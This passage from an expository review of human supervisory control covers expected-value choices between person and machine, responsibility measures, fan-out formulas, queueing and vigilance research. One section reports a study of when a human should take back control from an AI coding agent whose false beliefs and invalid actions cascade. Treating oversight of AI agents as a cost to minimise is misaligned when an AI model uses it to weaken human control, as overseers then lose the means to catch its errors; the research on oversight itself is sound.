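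Sheridan and Rouse also asked what kind of signal would have made each person's choices nearly optimal, and measured the person's error by the gap between that signal and the real one. In the two-minute example, a supervisor who looks every minute behaves as if s were 2 instead of 0.5, or as if the machine went wrong four times as fast. This comparison measures how overcautious the supervisor is, but it can't show whether they misjudge the machine or dislike uncertainty. People who watch reliable automation for long periods often look too seldom.

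### Who should respond to a failure

Looking is only useful if someone then recognises the failure and acts. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, give a criterion for deciding whether a person or a machine should do this. They choose the one with the better expected value, calculated from the probability of a failure, the rates at which each misses failures and raises false alarms, and the costs and benefits of right and wrong decisions.

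Leaving out the benefits of correct decisions, the expected cost of each check is

p × (1 − h) × M + (1 − p) × f × F

where p is the chance of a failure, h is the share of failures detected, f is the false-alarm rate, M is the cost of a miss and F is the cost of a false alarm.

Suppose a failure is present in one check out of 100, a miss costs 1,000 and a false alarm costs 20. A person who detects 80% of failures and raises false alarms in 2% of normal checks costs an average of 2.00 per check in misses and 0.40 in false alarms, or 2.40 in total. A machine that detects 95% of failures but raises false alarms in 10% of normal checks costs 0.50 and 1.98, or 2.48 in total. The person is therefore slightly cheaper if their attention is free. Adding a charge of 0.50 per check for attention raises the person's cost to 2.90 and makes the machine the better choice, as would any charge above about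 0.08.

Sheridan and Parasuraman note that the method can also be used to compare different modes of automation. The next table extends the example to two common ways of combining a person and a machine, assuming that they make errors independently and that working together doesn't change either one's error rates.

| Arrangement | Misses | False alarms | Attention | Total per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
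| Person alone | 2.00 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 2.90 |
| Machine alone | 0.50 | 1.98 | 0 | 2.48 |
| Machine raises the alarm, person must confirm it | 2.40 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 2.49 |
| Both check everything, either can act | 0.10 | 2.34 | 0.50 | 2.94 |

Asking the person to confirm alarms removes nearly all the false ones, and the person is needed in only about one check out of nine. But the person also rejects a fifth of the real failures that the machine found, and at these costs the extra misses cancel the gain. Letting either the machine or the person act catches 99% of failures but costs the most. It would cost the least if each miss cost 10,000 instead of 1,000.

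Assuming that the person and the machine make errors independently makes the combined arrangements in which either can act look better than they are. A person and a machine that rely on the same faulty sensor will tend to miss the same failures, so the real miss rate would be higher than 0.10.

The comparison between person and machine is also sensitive to the failure rate. If the person's attention is treated as free, the two have equal expected costs when a failure is present in about 1.06% of checks, just above the 1% in the example. Near that rate, choosing the wrong one adds little to the expected cost. If failures were present in 2% of checks, however, the expected cost would be 4.39 for the person and 2.96 for the machine. Minimising the average cost can also be the wrong goal when a single missed failure could destroy the plant, and Sheridan and Parasuraman discuss some criteria other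 than expected value.

A fixed choice between person and machine doesn't account for changes during the work. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, argues that designers have to decide "who does what and when", because people tire and some tasks become too hard under time pressure. In the example, if fatigue lowers the person's detection rate from 80% to 70%, the person's cost rises by 1.00 per check, and the machine becomes the lower-cost option even if the cost of attention is set to zero. Adaptive automation shifts control in response to such changes.

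Inagaki's examples come from aviation. On some aircraft, if an engine catches fire during take-off, the fire bell stays silent until the aircraft reaches a certain height, such as 400 feet, or until some time, such as 25 seconds, has passed since it reached the speed at which the crew must decide whether to continue. Even a correct alarm can do harm if it sounds at the wrong moment.

The opposite case is the 1995 crash of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia. After a warning that the ground was close, the pilots applied full thrust but did not retract the speed brakes, which they had extended earlier to descend. Inagaki argues that retracting them automatically could have prevented the crash. This is a good candidate for automation without prior approval under the expected-value formula, because pilots almost never want full thrust and speed brakes together, so false alarms would be rare, and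 a crew with seconds left may easily miss the problem.

Such a mechanism conflicts with the principle that the human should always have final authority over the automation. Inagaki thinks qualitative debate can't settle the conflict and calls for mathematical models, simulations and experiments to show when the machine should be able to shift control by itself.

### How much the person adds

Companies and governments often keep a person in an automated process so that someone is responsible for the result. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, ask how much that person actually contributes to the result. They start from the four stages of automation in Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens's 2000 model and track how information flows between person and machine at each stage.

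Their measure uses entropy, a quantity from information theory that expresses uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of zero. Douer and Meyer define human responsibility as

responsibility = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

Z is the action the whole system carries out, and Y is everything the automation measured, concluded and selected. H(Z) is the uncertainty about the action before one knows Y, and H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty that remains afterward, which only the person can account for. The ratio is 0 if the automation's variables completely determine the action, and 1 if the action is independent of them.

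Suppose a machine recommends acting in half of all cases, and an operator makes the final decision. If the operator overrides the recommendation in one case out of 10, for reasons unrelated to anything the machine measured, the measure is 0.47. It falls to 0.08 if the operator does so in one case out of 100, and to 0.01 at one out of 1,000. All three examples are at level 5 on Sheridan's scale, because the machine does nothing without the operator's approval. The time spent on each approval may also be the same in all three.

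Douer and Meyer applied the measure to a weapon system that detects objects and helps an operator decide which ones are targets. Targets and harmless objects look somewhat alike, and neither the operator nor the machine can tell them apart perfectly. They found that the operator's share of responsibility is often low, even when the design gives the operator major functions, and concluded that general policies of keeping a human in the loop are misleading. The US Department of Defense, for instance, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". An operator with no independent source of information can satisfy that wording while adding almost nothing to the decision, and may still be blamed if the system fails.

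The measure captures influence rather than usefulness. An operator who ignored the machine and tossed a coin would score 1, because the machine's variables would not help predict the action, while an expert who always agreed with an excellent machine would score 0. Because the measure averages over all situations, an operator whose only intervention in 1,000 cases prevents a disaster also scores close to 0. To know whether supervision is worth paying for, a designer also needs the expected-value calculation, which accounts for what each intervention saves.

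### Taking control back from an AI agent

In the expected-value example, each check is independent of the others. But in a long task, one error by an AI agent can lead to more. A coding agent that misreads a failing test may edit the wrong file, then misdiagnose the next problem because the result of that edit is misleading. In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) model a project that alternates between a person and an agent when errors can build on each other in this way.

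They count two kinds of incident. One is a false belief about the project, such as an agent's report that a setup step is missing from a file that contains it. The other is an invalid action, such as trying to open a script at a path that does not exist. Each incident makes further incidents of both kinds more likely for a while, and the effect fades with time. Mathematicians call this a Hawkes process. For a single kind of incident, the rate at time t is

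λ(t) = μ + (1 − e) × Σ φ(t − tᵢ)

where μ is a constant background rate, the sum runs over the times tᵢ of past incidents, φ is the fading effect of each one, and e is the supervisor's checking effort, from 0 to 1. Checking weakens the chain from one incident to the next, but it doesn't prevent the background incidents.

Checking prevents the most incidents where errors spread easily. If each incident sets off 0.75 others on average, one background incident leads to 1/(1 − 0.75) = 4 incidents in total. A supervisor who checks at half effort reduces the average to 0.375 and the total to 1.6. If each incident set off only 0.2 others, the same effort would reduce the total from 1.25 to 1.11.

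Yan and colleagues looked for such clustering in records of real agents. They identified incidents in 163 sessions of coding agents from five software repositories and held back 78 sessions, containing 52 incidents, to test predictions. A model that used earlier incidents predicted later ones better than a matched model that didn't. The same was true for failures in 950 runs of a benchmark in which agents face conflicting goals and constraints. Clustering alone doesn't prove that one error causes the next, because a difficult stretch of work could cause both. The records also don't show how much checking helps, so that part of the model is an assumption.

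The rest of the study took place in a simulation. At any time, either the person directs the work with the agent's help and chooses how much to check, or the agent works alone with a small automatic safeguard. The score rewards progress and final quality, and subtracts points for operation, checking, instability and each handover. The deduction for operation is larger when the person directs the work. Yan and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and reward, to find a good policy for how much to check and when to switch.

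The learned policy did better than leaving either party in charge throughout. When the agent started in control, the policy scored −93.6, against −98.1 for leaving the agent in control. When the person started in control, the policy scored −94.7, against −96.0 for keeping the person in control. In one simulated run, the policy became more likely to call the person back after a series of incidents. During quiet spells under human control, it checked less and became more likely to return the work to the agent.

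Yan and colleagues raised the fixed cost of human control by two thirds, from 0.75 to 1.25 times its normal value, and retrained the policy each time. The share of time under human control fell by about four fifths, from 76.0% to 13.7% when the agent started and from 99.6% to 19.1% when the person started. Incidents became more frequent and final quality fell, although the person checked harder during the remaining time in control. The rise in incidents held when Yan and colleagues varied the other settings, but the effects on quality and checking had exceptions.

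When people cost more in this simulation, the policy that maximises the score allows more incidents, so a rise in incidents does not mean that the policy has failed. A company that delegates on this basis would be accepting more errors in exchange for lower costs, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how accurately it has priced those errors.

Human control also increased with how readily errors spread. When the agent started, the human was in control 0.9% of the time if incidents had half their normal tendency to trigger others, 46.4% at the normal level, and 73.6% at one and a half times that level. Higher handover fees made the policy switch less and leave the work with whoever had started it, which makes the choice of who starts a project more important.

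The simulated supervisor learns of every incident immediately and without the effort of checking that Senders's and Sheridan's models account for. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that delays in detection could let incidents build up before a takeover and might make steady supervision more valuable. Their policy also sets only how often handovers happen, so the moment of takeover is partly random. They exclude emergencies that require an immediate override.

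### Where the numbers come from

Some inputs are easy to obtain. An engineer can record a gauge's readings to find the highest frequency at which they vary, and time how long people take to read it. The price of a minute of attention can be estimated roughly from wages. For a machine that breaks down every few hours, the engineer can get the failure rate and the cost of each stoppage from maintenance logs.

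The probability of a rare disaster and the damage it would do are much harder to estimate, and a few years of records may not include one. Detection rates are also hard to estimate because they depend on the task, the display and the person's state. Inagaki quotes Sheridan's 2002 remark that using lists comparing human and machine abilities requires context-specific data, and that "these data are mostly unavailable". The model of Yan and colleagues requires still more data, including a measurement of how checking affects later incidents.

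The inputs also influence one another. The expected-value formula treats the person's detection rate as fixed, but people check a machine less once they trust it, so a better machine may lower the detection rate that justified keeping the person. Participants in the workshop that Sheridan and Hennessy reported on concluded in 1983 that no single or simple model of supervisory control was yet appropriate. They still wanted models, because models describe human behaviour in numbers, which designers are used to working with.

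Senders and colleagues intended their theory for an operator at peak load, and wrote that the underloaded case was harder to analyse and, for many practical purposes, less important. Reliable automation has since made long quiet periods common in supervision. The square-root formula may well set a long interval between looks at a machine that fails once in a thousand hours, but it does not account for the chance that a bored supervisor forgets to look.

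## Models of how many machines one person can supervise

A supervisor who needs to check a machine only now and then can attend to other machines in between. Fan-out is the number of machines that one person can supervise effectively. In the early 2000s, computer scientists at Brigham Young University began to calculate it from two durations. Neglect time is how long a person can leave a machine alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the person must then attend to the machine to restore acceptable performance.

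### Two formulas for fan-out

In 2003, Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, began with the share of a person's time that one robot takes up. If NT is the neglect time and IT the interaction time, that share is

IT / (NT + IT)

A robot that runs alone for 9 minutes and then needs 1 minute of attention takes up a tenth of the person's time, so one person has time for ten such robots. Fan-out is therefore the inverse of the share:

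fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT = NT/IT + 1

The "plus one" is the robot the supervisor has just left. In the nine minutes before that robot needs attention again, the supervisor can spend one minute on each of nine others, for a total of ten.

A year later, Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, replaced neglect time with activity time (AT), which is how long a robot makes effective progress after an instruction, whether or not the person is watching it. Their formula is

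fan-out = AT / IT

To connect the two formulas, they wrote activity time as

AT = O × IT + NT

where O is the share of the interaction time during which the robot is also working. A car keeps moving while the driver steers, so O is 1, and activity time is the sum of the other two times. Dividing that sum by IT gives the 2003 formula again. Because the neglect time of a car is close to zero, its fan-out is about 1, and nobody can drive two cars at once.

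A factory robot that stands still while someone sets it up has an O of 0. With the same 9 minutes and 1 minute, the 2004 formula gives 9 instead of 10. Both numbers are right, because the supervisor looks after ten robots but one is always stopped for attention, which leaves nine working.

A longer neglect time doesn't necessarily make a robot more useful. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a slower robot takes longer to run into an obstacle, so its supervisor can ignore it for longer, but it also takes longer to reach its goal. A robot that accepts instructions in formal logic might work alone for hours, yet writing the instructions could use up all the time saved. Olsen and Goodrich also count reprogramming as interaction. Brooks and Sheridan's formula for the nut-removing arm left out this kind of time. When it is included, a robot that seems autonomous may take up most of its developer's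 day.

### Testing the formula with races

Interaction time is hard to measure because most of it is thinking. Olsen and Wood divide it into choosing which robot to help, recalling what that robot was doing, working out what it should do next, and giving the command. A stopwatch can time only the last step, which they found to be a minor part of the total when people control several robots.

Olsen and Wood therefore tested the formula indirectly. If it holds, dividing a robot's activity time by the measured fan-out should give the interaction time, and the result should be the same for robots that have the same controls but differ in ability. They called this result "interaction effort" because they could not be sure it was an exact time.

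One way to measure fan-out is to add robots until the team's performance stops improving, but this requires many runs for each team size. Olsen and Wood instead gave each person 18 simulated robots, more than anyone could handle, and counted how many were moving on average. The robots searched a maze for ten targets, and the person directed each robot by dragging a marker to where it should go. A "simple" robot stopped at the first obstacle, a "bounce" robot tried to get around it, and a "plan" robot worked out a path through everything within range of its sensors.

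The first participants were students who received a fixed payment, and some of them made little effort. Olsen and Wood then had groups of eight people race for cash prizes, and got higher and more uniform results. Obstacles covered 35% of the maze in one set of races and 22% in another.

| Robot | Fan-out, 35% obstacles | Interaction effort | Fan-out, 22% obstacles | Interaction effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
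| Simple | 1.46 | 3.06 | 1.84 | 2.88 |
| Bounce | 2.94 | 2.77 | 3.36 | 3.38 |
| Plan | 5.11 | 2.88 | 9.09 | 2.69 |

Fan-out rose several-fold with the robot's ability, while the computed effort stayed near 3. The differences in effort were not statistically significant. These results support the formula, but with eight people per race they don't prove that the effort was equal. The highest effort value is about a quarter above the lowest.

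Olsen and Wood also made the interface worse by reducing the screen resolution, so that people had to scroll around the maze, and the measured effort rose by 25% to 46%. The increase was largest for the simple robots, whose fan-out fell to 1.12. People using them were in effect driving one robot, with little planning, and the formula no longer gave the same effort for all three types of robot.

Another set of races varied the robots' speed. As the bounce robots became faster, fan-out fell from 4.44 to 1.62, and the computed effort fell from 3.51 to 2.53. Olsen and Wood suggest that people with fewer active robots spend less time monitoring and switching between them. If so, interaction time grows with the number of machines, and a designer who measures it with one machine will overestimate how many a person can supervise.

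### How long a robot can do without attention

A robot's neglect time depends on what level of performance counts as acceptable. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, measured how a robot's performance declines after its operator turns away and how it recovers once the operator returns. A designer sets a minimum level of performance and uses the two curves to find how long the robot can be neglected and how long the operator must then attend to it. Raising the minimum shortens the neglect time, so the same robot has a lower fan-out in a job that requires better performance.

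In their main experiment, 40 students guided simulated robots through mazes, each using two of three control schemes. With teleoperation, they steered by joystick while the robot avoided obstacles. With point-to-point control, they told it what to do at the next junction. With scripted control, they laid out a series of points for it to visit. Between interactions, the software made them control a second robot or do two-digit sums until a set time had passed. The experimenters could then see how much each robot's performance suffered after, say, 10 or 30 seconds of neglect.

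After 30 seconds, a scripted robot was working at about 40% of its capacity, while robots under the other two schemes were at or near zero. Operators had to attend almost constantly to a teleoperated robot to keep its average performance at 30%. But the teleoperated robot recovered fastest once they returned to it, and it and the point-to-point robot both peaked higher than the scripted one.

The results were different in a smaller test with a real robot in a condemned building. Eight students who had driven the robot before used point-to-point and scripted control, and played Tetris in between. Scripted control still tolerated neglect better, but point-to-point control gave higher performance while the operator was attending to the robot. The robot's estimate of its own position was often slightly off, so it didn't always go to the points the operator had marked. A fan-out computed in a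 simulator that always gives robots their correct position can therefore be too high.

Crandall and colleagues also asked whether measurements of individual robots can predict how a team will perform. They measured 13 people, predicted how quickly three-robot teams would find nine goals, and then had 24 other people supervise such teams. The predictions were close in simple mazes. In complex mazes with less autonomous robots, the teams finished much sooner than predicted. Any robot could collect any goal, so operators parked robots in different parts of the maze and ignored those with no goal nearby. The model still ranked the combinations of control schemes almost correctly, which may be enough for a designer choosing between them.

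### Three ways to keep a machine waiting

The basic formula assumes that a supervisor turns to each machine the moment it needs help. *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) identified three kinds of wait time that this leaves out. Suppose three drones need help at once. The first waits while the operator works out a new route for it, which is interaction wait time. The second waits in a queue until the operator has finished with the first. The third waits because the operator hasn't noticed its message, which is a loss of situation awareness.

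Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, revised the formula to include these delays:

fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

WT is the time spent in the queue plus the time before anyone notices the problem. It excludes interaction wait time, which is already part of IT. In the earlier example, adding two minutes of waiting to the one-minute interaction reduces the fan-out from 10 to 9/3 + 1 = 4.

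Four machines would occupy the supervisor for only four minutes in every twelve, because each would go through a 12-minute cycle of nine minutes working, two waiting and one receiving attention. The revised formula counts the time a machine spends waiting as time the supervisor spends working. Cummings and Mitchell justify this by describing the wait as time the supervisor should have spent on the machine, and they present the result as an upper limit, not an exact prediction.

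### Four drones and four levels of help

To measure the waits, Mitchell and his co-authors built a simulation in which one person supervised four armed drones on a mission to destroy air defences. The drones flew planned routes by themselves. The operator had to change the routes when new threats or orders came up and, in most versions, to arm and fire the weapons within set times. Twelve people took part, most of them with military or flying experience, and three used each version of the display:

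- The manual version listed the schedule as a table of text.
- The passive version showed the same schedule as a timeline.
- The active version also highlighted periods when several drones would need attention at once, and suggested postponing some targets.
- The "superactive" version armed and fired automatically unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. This is management by exception, or level 6 on Sheridan's scale.

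Each person did one 30-minute session with seven events that required new plans and one with thirteen. Drones waited an average of 264 seconds per session for the operator to notice that they needed something, 82 seconds during interactions, and 35 seconds in the queue. Waiting to be noticed made up 63% of all waiting time in the easier session and 72% in the harder one.

For the harder session, Cummings and Mitchell found that including the waits reduced the computed fan-out by 36% to 67%, depending on the display. The 36% reduction was for management by exception, where automatic firing had removed much of the operators' routine work. Cummings and Mitchell attribute this loss to lapses such as failing to notice that a drone was heading into danger or needed a new target. Automating more of the work can therefore shorten interactions and queues but still leave capacity more than a third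 below what the basic formula predicts.

Operators performed worst with the active display in the harder session. Its advice was meant to save them work but gave them more to do. They kept requesting postponements to smooth out busy periods later in the schedule, and overlooked drones that needed help immediately.

Mitchell and colleagues found that operators with more unnoticed waiting scored much lower (a correlation of −0.89). The correlation with score was −0.59 for queueing and weak for interaction wait time. These figures partly reflect the scoring, since a missed target both lowered the score and added 30 seconds of waiting. With three people per display, one inattentive participant could also change a result considerably. The overall effect of the display on unnoticed waiting was not statistically significant.

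### The supervisor as a queue with one server

Mitchell and colleagues describe the operator as the single server of a queue, like the only cashier in a shop, except that an urgent task can interrupt the current one. They note that a small change in the time per task can cause a much larger change in the time spent waiting. The simplest queueing formula shows why. If requests arrive at random and take varying amounts of time, the average wait before service begins is

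wait = S × ρ / (1 − ρ)

where S is the average time per request and ρ is the share of time that the server is busy. At one minute per request, the average wait is 1 minute when the supervisor is busy half the time, 4 minutes at 80%, 9 minutes at 90% and 19 minutes at 95%. Requests come in bunches, and a supervisor who is nearly always busy has few free minutes in which to clear a backlog. At 80%, making each request just 10% longer doubles the wait to about 8 minutes.

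This formula assumes an unlimited number of machines. In a small fleet, the queue grows more slowly because a machine that is already waiting can't make another request. The next table covers machines that run for an average of 9 minutes and then need an average of 1 minute of attention, with both times varying at random. It assumes that a machine needing attention stands still until the supervisor has finished with it, and that the supervisor notices every request immediately.

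| Machines | Supervisor busy | Average wait in the queue | Machines working, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 0.1 minutes | 1.8 |
| 4 | 39% | 0.4 minutes | 3.5 |
| 6 | 56% | 0.7 minutes | 5.0 |
| 8 | 71% | 1.3 minutes | 6.4 |
| 10 | 83% | 2.0 minutes | 7.5 |
| 12 | 92% | 3.1 minutes | 8.3 |
| 15 | 98% | 5.3 minutes | 8.8 |

The basic formula gives a fan-out of ten for these machines, but a supervisor could reach that only if the machines needed help in perfect rotation. If they need help at random times, a supervisor of ten machines keeps only 7.5 working on average. Adding five more machines raises that number by only 1.3 and more than doubles the wait for help.

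The supervisor also needs some slack. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which people's performance fell markedly once they were busy more than 70% of the time. In this example, the supervisor stays under that limit with seven machines and slightly exceeds it with eight. An owner might accept more machines if they merely stand idle while waiting, but even seven could be too many if they are drones that may fly into enemy fire while they wait.

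The table also shows a difficulty with the revised fan-out formula, because the wait depends on the number of machines. The two-minute wait that reduced the fan-out from 10 to 4 is about what the queue produces with ten machines. With four machines, the wait is only 0.4 minutes, and the formula gives a fan-out of 7.6. The fan-out equals the number of machines that produced the wait only when there are about six. Cummings and Mitchell's waits all came from people supervising four drones, so anyone who puts them into the formula is assuming that they would stay the same with a different number.

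### Comparing the formulas with the best team size

Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, tested the formulas more directly. Twelve people supervised teams of two, four, six and eight simulated robots, which had eight minutes to fetch objects from a maze before it "blew up". Before a robot could pick up an object, the operator had to find a city on a map of the United States, a task that stood in for work such as identifying an object on video. The score was the number of objects brought out minus the number of robots left inside.

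The number of objects collected rose as teams grew from two robots to six, then levelled off. Teams of six or eight lost more robots than smaller teams. The best team size was therefore between four and six, depending on how much a robot was worth compared with an object.

Crandall and Cummings then checked whether measurements from a single team size would have predicted this result:

- The average number of active robots gave a reasonable estimate of about four when they measured it with eight robots. With smaller teams, it was too low, since nobody can keep more robots active than they have.
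- The formula NT/IT + 1 gave a higher answer the more robots the measured team had. Only the figures from teams of six and eight led to an estimate between four and six.
- The formula with wait times gave similar answers for every team size, but they were all too low.
- The 2005 method of Crandall and colleagues, which also uses the robots' performance, predicted a best size of five from the six-robot teams and three from all the others.

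None of the methods consistently found the right range, mainly because neglect time changed with team size. People with two robots had time to spare and kept correcting them, which shortened the periods of neglect. People with eight left the robots alone until they reached their goals and sent them deeper into the maze, so each trip took longer. Interaction time differed by only 2.3 seconds between the smallest and largest teams.

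Olsen and Wood had run into the same problem earlier. They first tried to measure neglect time by placing a robot at random, giving it a goal and timing how long it made progress unsupervised. Operators left robots alone for far shorter periods than this, because they saw dead ends coming or didn't trust the robot to get out of trouble. The neglect time relevant to fan-out depends on how much the supervisor trusts the machine and how much else there is to do.

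### Simulating the supervisor

Crandall and Cummings built a discrete-event simulation because a formula based on averages can't represent an operator who picks the wrong robot or many problems occurring at once. The simulation jumps from one event to the next and draws the time between them at random. They used data from one team size to model how robots behave with and without attention, how long the operator takes to choose a robot, and which one the operator chooses. They then ran the simulation 10,000 times for each team size.

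The simulation followed the trend of the real results, though it tended to predict slightly too few objects and too many lost robots. It predicted well for the team size that supplied the data and less well for sizes further from it. Forecasts for large teams from the two-robot data were the least accurate, which is a problem for a designer who has only two prototypes.

Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2011), in *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control*, used such a model to give advice. In an earlier study with 16 participants and the same kind of mission, teams of eight robots did worse than teams of six. The operators could have avoided this by leaving two robots outside, but only three used fewer robots. Most sent in more robots than they could get out, and spent the last minute trying to rescue them. Giving a person more machines than they can supervise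 can thus reduce the total work done, even if they are free not to use the extra ones.

The researchers used the model to search for a better order for attending to the robots. The model predicted that the best order would raise the score of an eight-robot team by nearly three points. They then tested the recommendations with 12 new participants, who either chose robots themselves, saw the recommended ones highlighted, or had the computer choose for them. Scores did not differ significantly among the three arrangements, and automatic selection had the lowest average.

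Two small changes had made the forecast inaccurate. A computer upgrade had made the mouse's scroll wheel more sensitive, which cut the average time to find a city from 20 seconds to 15. The researchers corrected for that, but the forecast for automatic selection was still too optimistic. People took 1.6 seconds longer per interaction when the computer chose the robot, apparently because they first had to work out what was happening to it. When the researchers also accounted for this delay, the predictions fell within the margin of error.

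That agreement shows that the simulation combines its inputs sensibly. It is weaker evidence that the simulation can predict how a new design will perform, because the researchers learned the correct interaction times only by testing the design on people. They concluded that such a model should guide an operator's attention and leave the final choice to the operator.

### Machines that depend on each other

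All the fan-out formulas assume that the machines are independent, so neglecting one has no effect on the others. The basic version also assumes that the machines are alike and that their neglect and interaction times are stable. It needs only a small change to cover teams of different machines. Crandall and colleagues check whether each robot's neglect time is long enough for the supervisor to deal with all the others.

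Dependence between machines is harder to model. If two robots are pushing a box and one stops, the box turns or stops, however well the other robot is working. The supervisor must then return to the second robot because the first has stopped, regardless of how long the second could otherwise have worked before its own performance declined.

An extension of the neglect-time model deals with this by adding occupied time, the part of one robot's neglect time that the supervisor spends on other robots to keep them in step with it. Coordination demand is the ratio of the two:

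coordination demand = occupied time / neglect time

Coordination demand is 0 for independent robots and 1 when coordination uses up all the neglect time. If a robot can run alone for 9 minutes but the supervisor must spend 3 of them coordinating it with its partner, the coordination demand is one third. That leaves 6 minutes for other work, whereas the basic formula would count all 9.

In an experiment on this measure, 14 people used two simulated robots to push a box along a hallway, with a matching task to do whenever they had time. When they steered the robots directly, the coordination demand was 1, and nobody did any of the matching task. When they could set points for the robots to drive to, both robots could move at once and people had some free time. They had less free time when one robot was a weaker model, because the uneven pushing kept turning the box and they had to correct it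 more often.

Dependence can also make supervision easier. The operators who did better than predicted with Crandall and colleagues' three-robot teams did so because any robot could take over another's goal, which let them ignore one. The effect on fan-out depends on whether the machines can replace each other or must act together. Two robots pushing a box may need more attention than two working separately, while a group that divides up its own tasks may need less.

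## Experiments on watching automation and taking back control

The fan-out formulas assume that supervisors who turn to a machine will recognise what is wrong and still know how to fix it. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, gave reasons to doubt both assumptions. She observed that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. Operators are then left mostly with watching the system, which people do badly, and handling emergencies with skills they no longer practise.

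### Skills that fade and knowledge that takes time

An experienced operator brings an industrial process to a new setting with a few well-timed actions, while a beginner overcorrects and makes the output swing around the target. Physical skills fade without use, so Bainbridge argued that an expert who has only been watching the automation may control the process like a beginner after taking over. Operators also tend to take over when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual.

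Operators need knowledge of the plant to diagnose a fault. They recall this knowledge less easily the less they use it, and they do not learn it well in a classroom. In the early 1980s, many operators watching automated plants had once run them by hand. Bainbridge reported a concern that later generations would lack this experience.

Operators also need to know what the plant is doing now. On manually controlled plants, some came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A supervisor who has to act at once doesn't have that time. Bainbridge therefore argued that a manual shutdown is workable if the process can run for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening, but that the response has to be automatic if a failure develops within seconds. If engineers can't make that response reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should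 not build the plant.

Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most operator training, because their operators get the least practice on the job. Supervision therefore takes more training per intervention as the automation improves. For example, an operator who trains for 20 hours a year and intervenes 100 times needs 12 minutes of training per intervention. If better automation reduces the interventions to two a year, that rises to 10 hours.

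### The clock test

Evidence for Bainbridge's claim that people watch badly goes back to the Second World War. British airborne radar observers searching the Bay of Biscay for German submarines missed more of them the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked for a study of the problem, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth built a laboratory version of the task. A six-inch pointer moved around a blank white surface in equal steps, one per second, and skipped a step 12 times in 20 minutes. Observers had to report the skips.

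Shalev, in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, writes that performance declined drastically after the first half hour and stayed low. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review from the National Academies, reports a smaller decline, with accuracy falling by about 10% after half an hour and more slowly during the rest of the two-hour session. Across many later experiments, the decline was complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15 minutes.

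Bainbridge wrote that it was "impossible" for even highly motivated people to maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. That overstates a 10% decline, although a decline of that size can be serious if a missed submarine then attacks a ship.

Mackworth also varied the conditions. Observers who took a half-hour break after their first half hour recovered fully. Others watched the clock while waiting for instructions by telephone. Waiting for the call lowered their performance overall, but their performance rose sharply when a message after an hour encouraged them to try harder. Another group had a second display showing an aircraft that supposedly entered a danger zone after an hour. Mackworth warned them to expect more signals then, but the warning made no difference.

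Full recovery after a break suggests that having two people take turns would help. An hour of watching would then require two person-hours instead of one, unless the person on break can do other useful work.

### Missing a signal and hesitating to report it

An observer can miss a signal because they can't tell it from noise or because they need to be more certain before reporting it. Researchers separate the two by counting false alarms as well as correct detections. If detections fall while false alarms rise or stay level, the observer has become worse at telling signals from noise. If both fall, the observer may just have become more cautious.

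The National Academies review found that correct detections and false alarms both usually fall over time, often because observers become more cautious about reporting a signal. They may learn how rare the signals are and adjust their expectations. Their ability to perceive signals seems to get worse mainly in very demanding tasks, with faint signals, rapid events or a heavy memory load.

Caution may be sensible when misses and false alarms cost about the same, but a supervisor's misses usually cost far more. In the earlier expected-value example, a fall in the detection rate from 80% to 70% added 1.00 to the cost of each check. If growing caution caused that fall and also halved the person's false alarms, having fewer false alarms would save only 0.20 per check.

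The decline also depends on the task. When Harry Jerison asked people to watch three displays at once, they got worse from the first signal. Yet when J. A. Adams and colleagues had people watch between 6 and 36 sources for several hours, they found little or no decline, although the observers missed signals throughout. Later experiments confirmed that a more mentally demanding task can prevent the decline, but only up to a fairly low level of demand. A designer therefore can't assume that operators in any particular control room will follow Mackworth's curve.

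### Why watching is tiring

For a long time, psychologists attributed the decline to boredom, reasoning that people become less alert during easy, monotonous tasks. If that were right, a supervisor watching reliable automation would be underworked, and a company might reasonably give that person more machines.

Workload ratings suggest the opposite. Grier et al. (2003) described vigilance tasks as imposing a substantial workload and often considerable stress. They considered this consistent with a decline in people's capacity to process information rather than in their alertness. In *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* (2008), Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews based the title's conclusion on a review of studies of task type, perceived workload, brain activity and stress. People became less engaged and more distressed during vigilance tasks, especially when the tasks were harder.

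The dispute continues, and Helton and Russell (2015) describe competing models based on underload and overload, along with attempts to combine them. They also distinguish the overload theory, in which the task uses up specific mental resources, from the idea that people run out of willpower. Whether the cause is underload or overload, time the supervisor spends only watching is not free time, but the remedy differs. Extra work might help a bored supervisor but would make things worse for one whose attention is already fully used.

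### Complacency with an imperfect monitor

People in vigilance experiments usually only watch, whereas supervisors often watch one automated task while doing others by hand. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) studied this mix of watching and manual work with a simple flight simulation in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*. The journal article on this research, *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), covers two experiments with 40 people in all.

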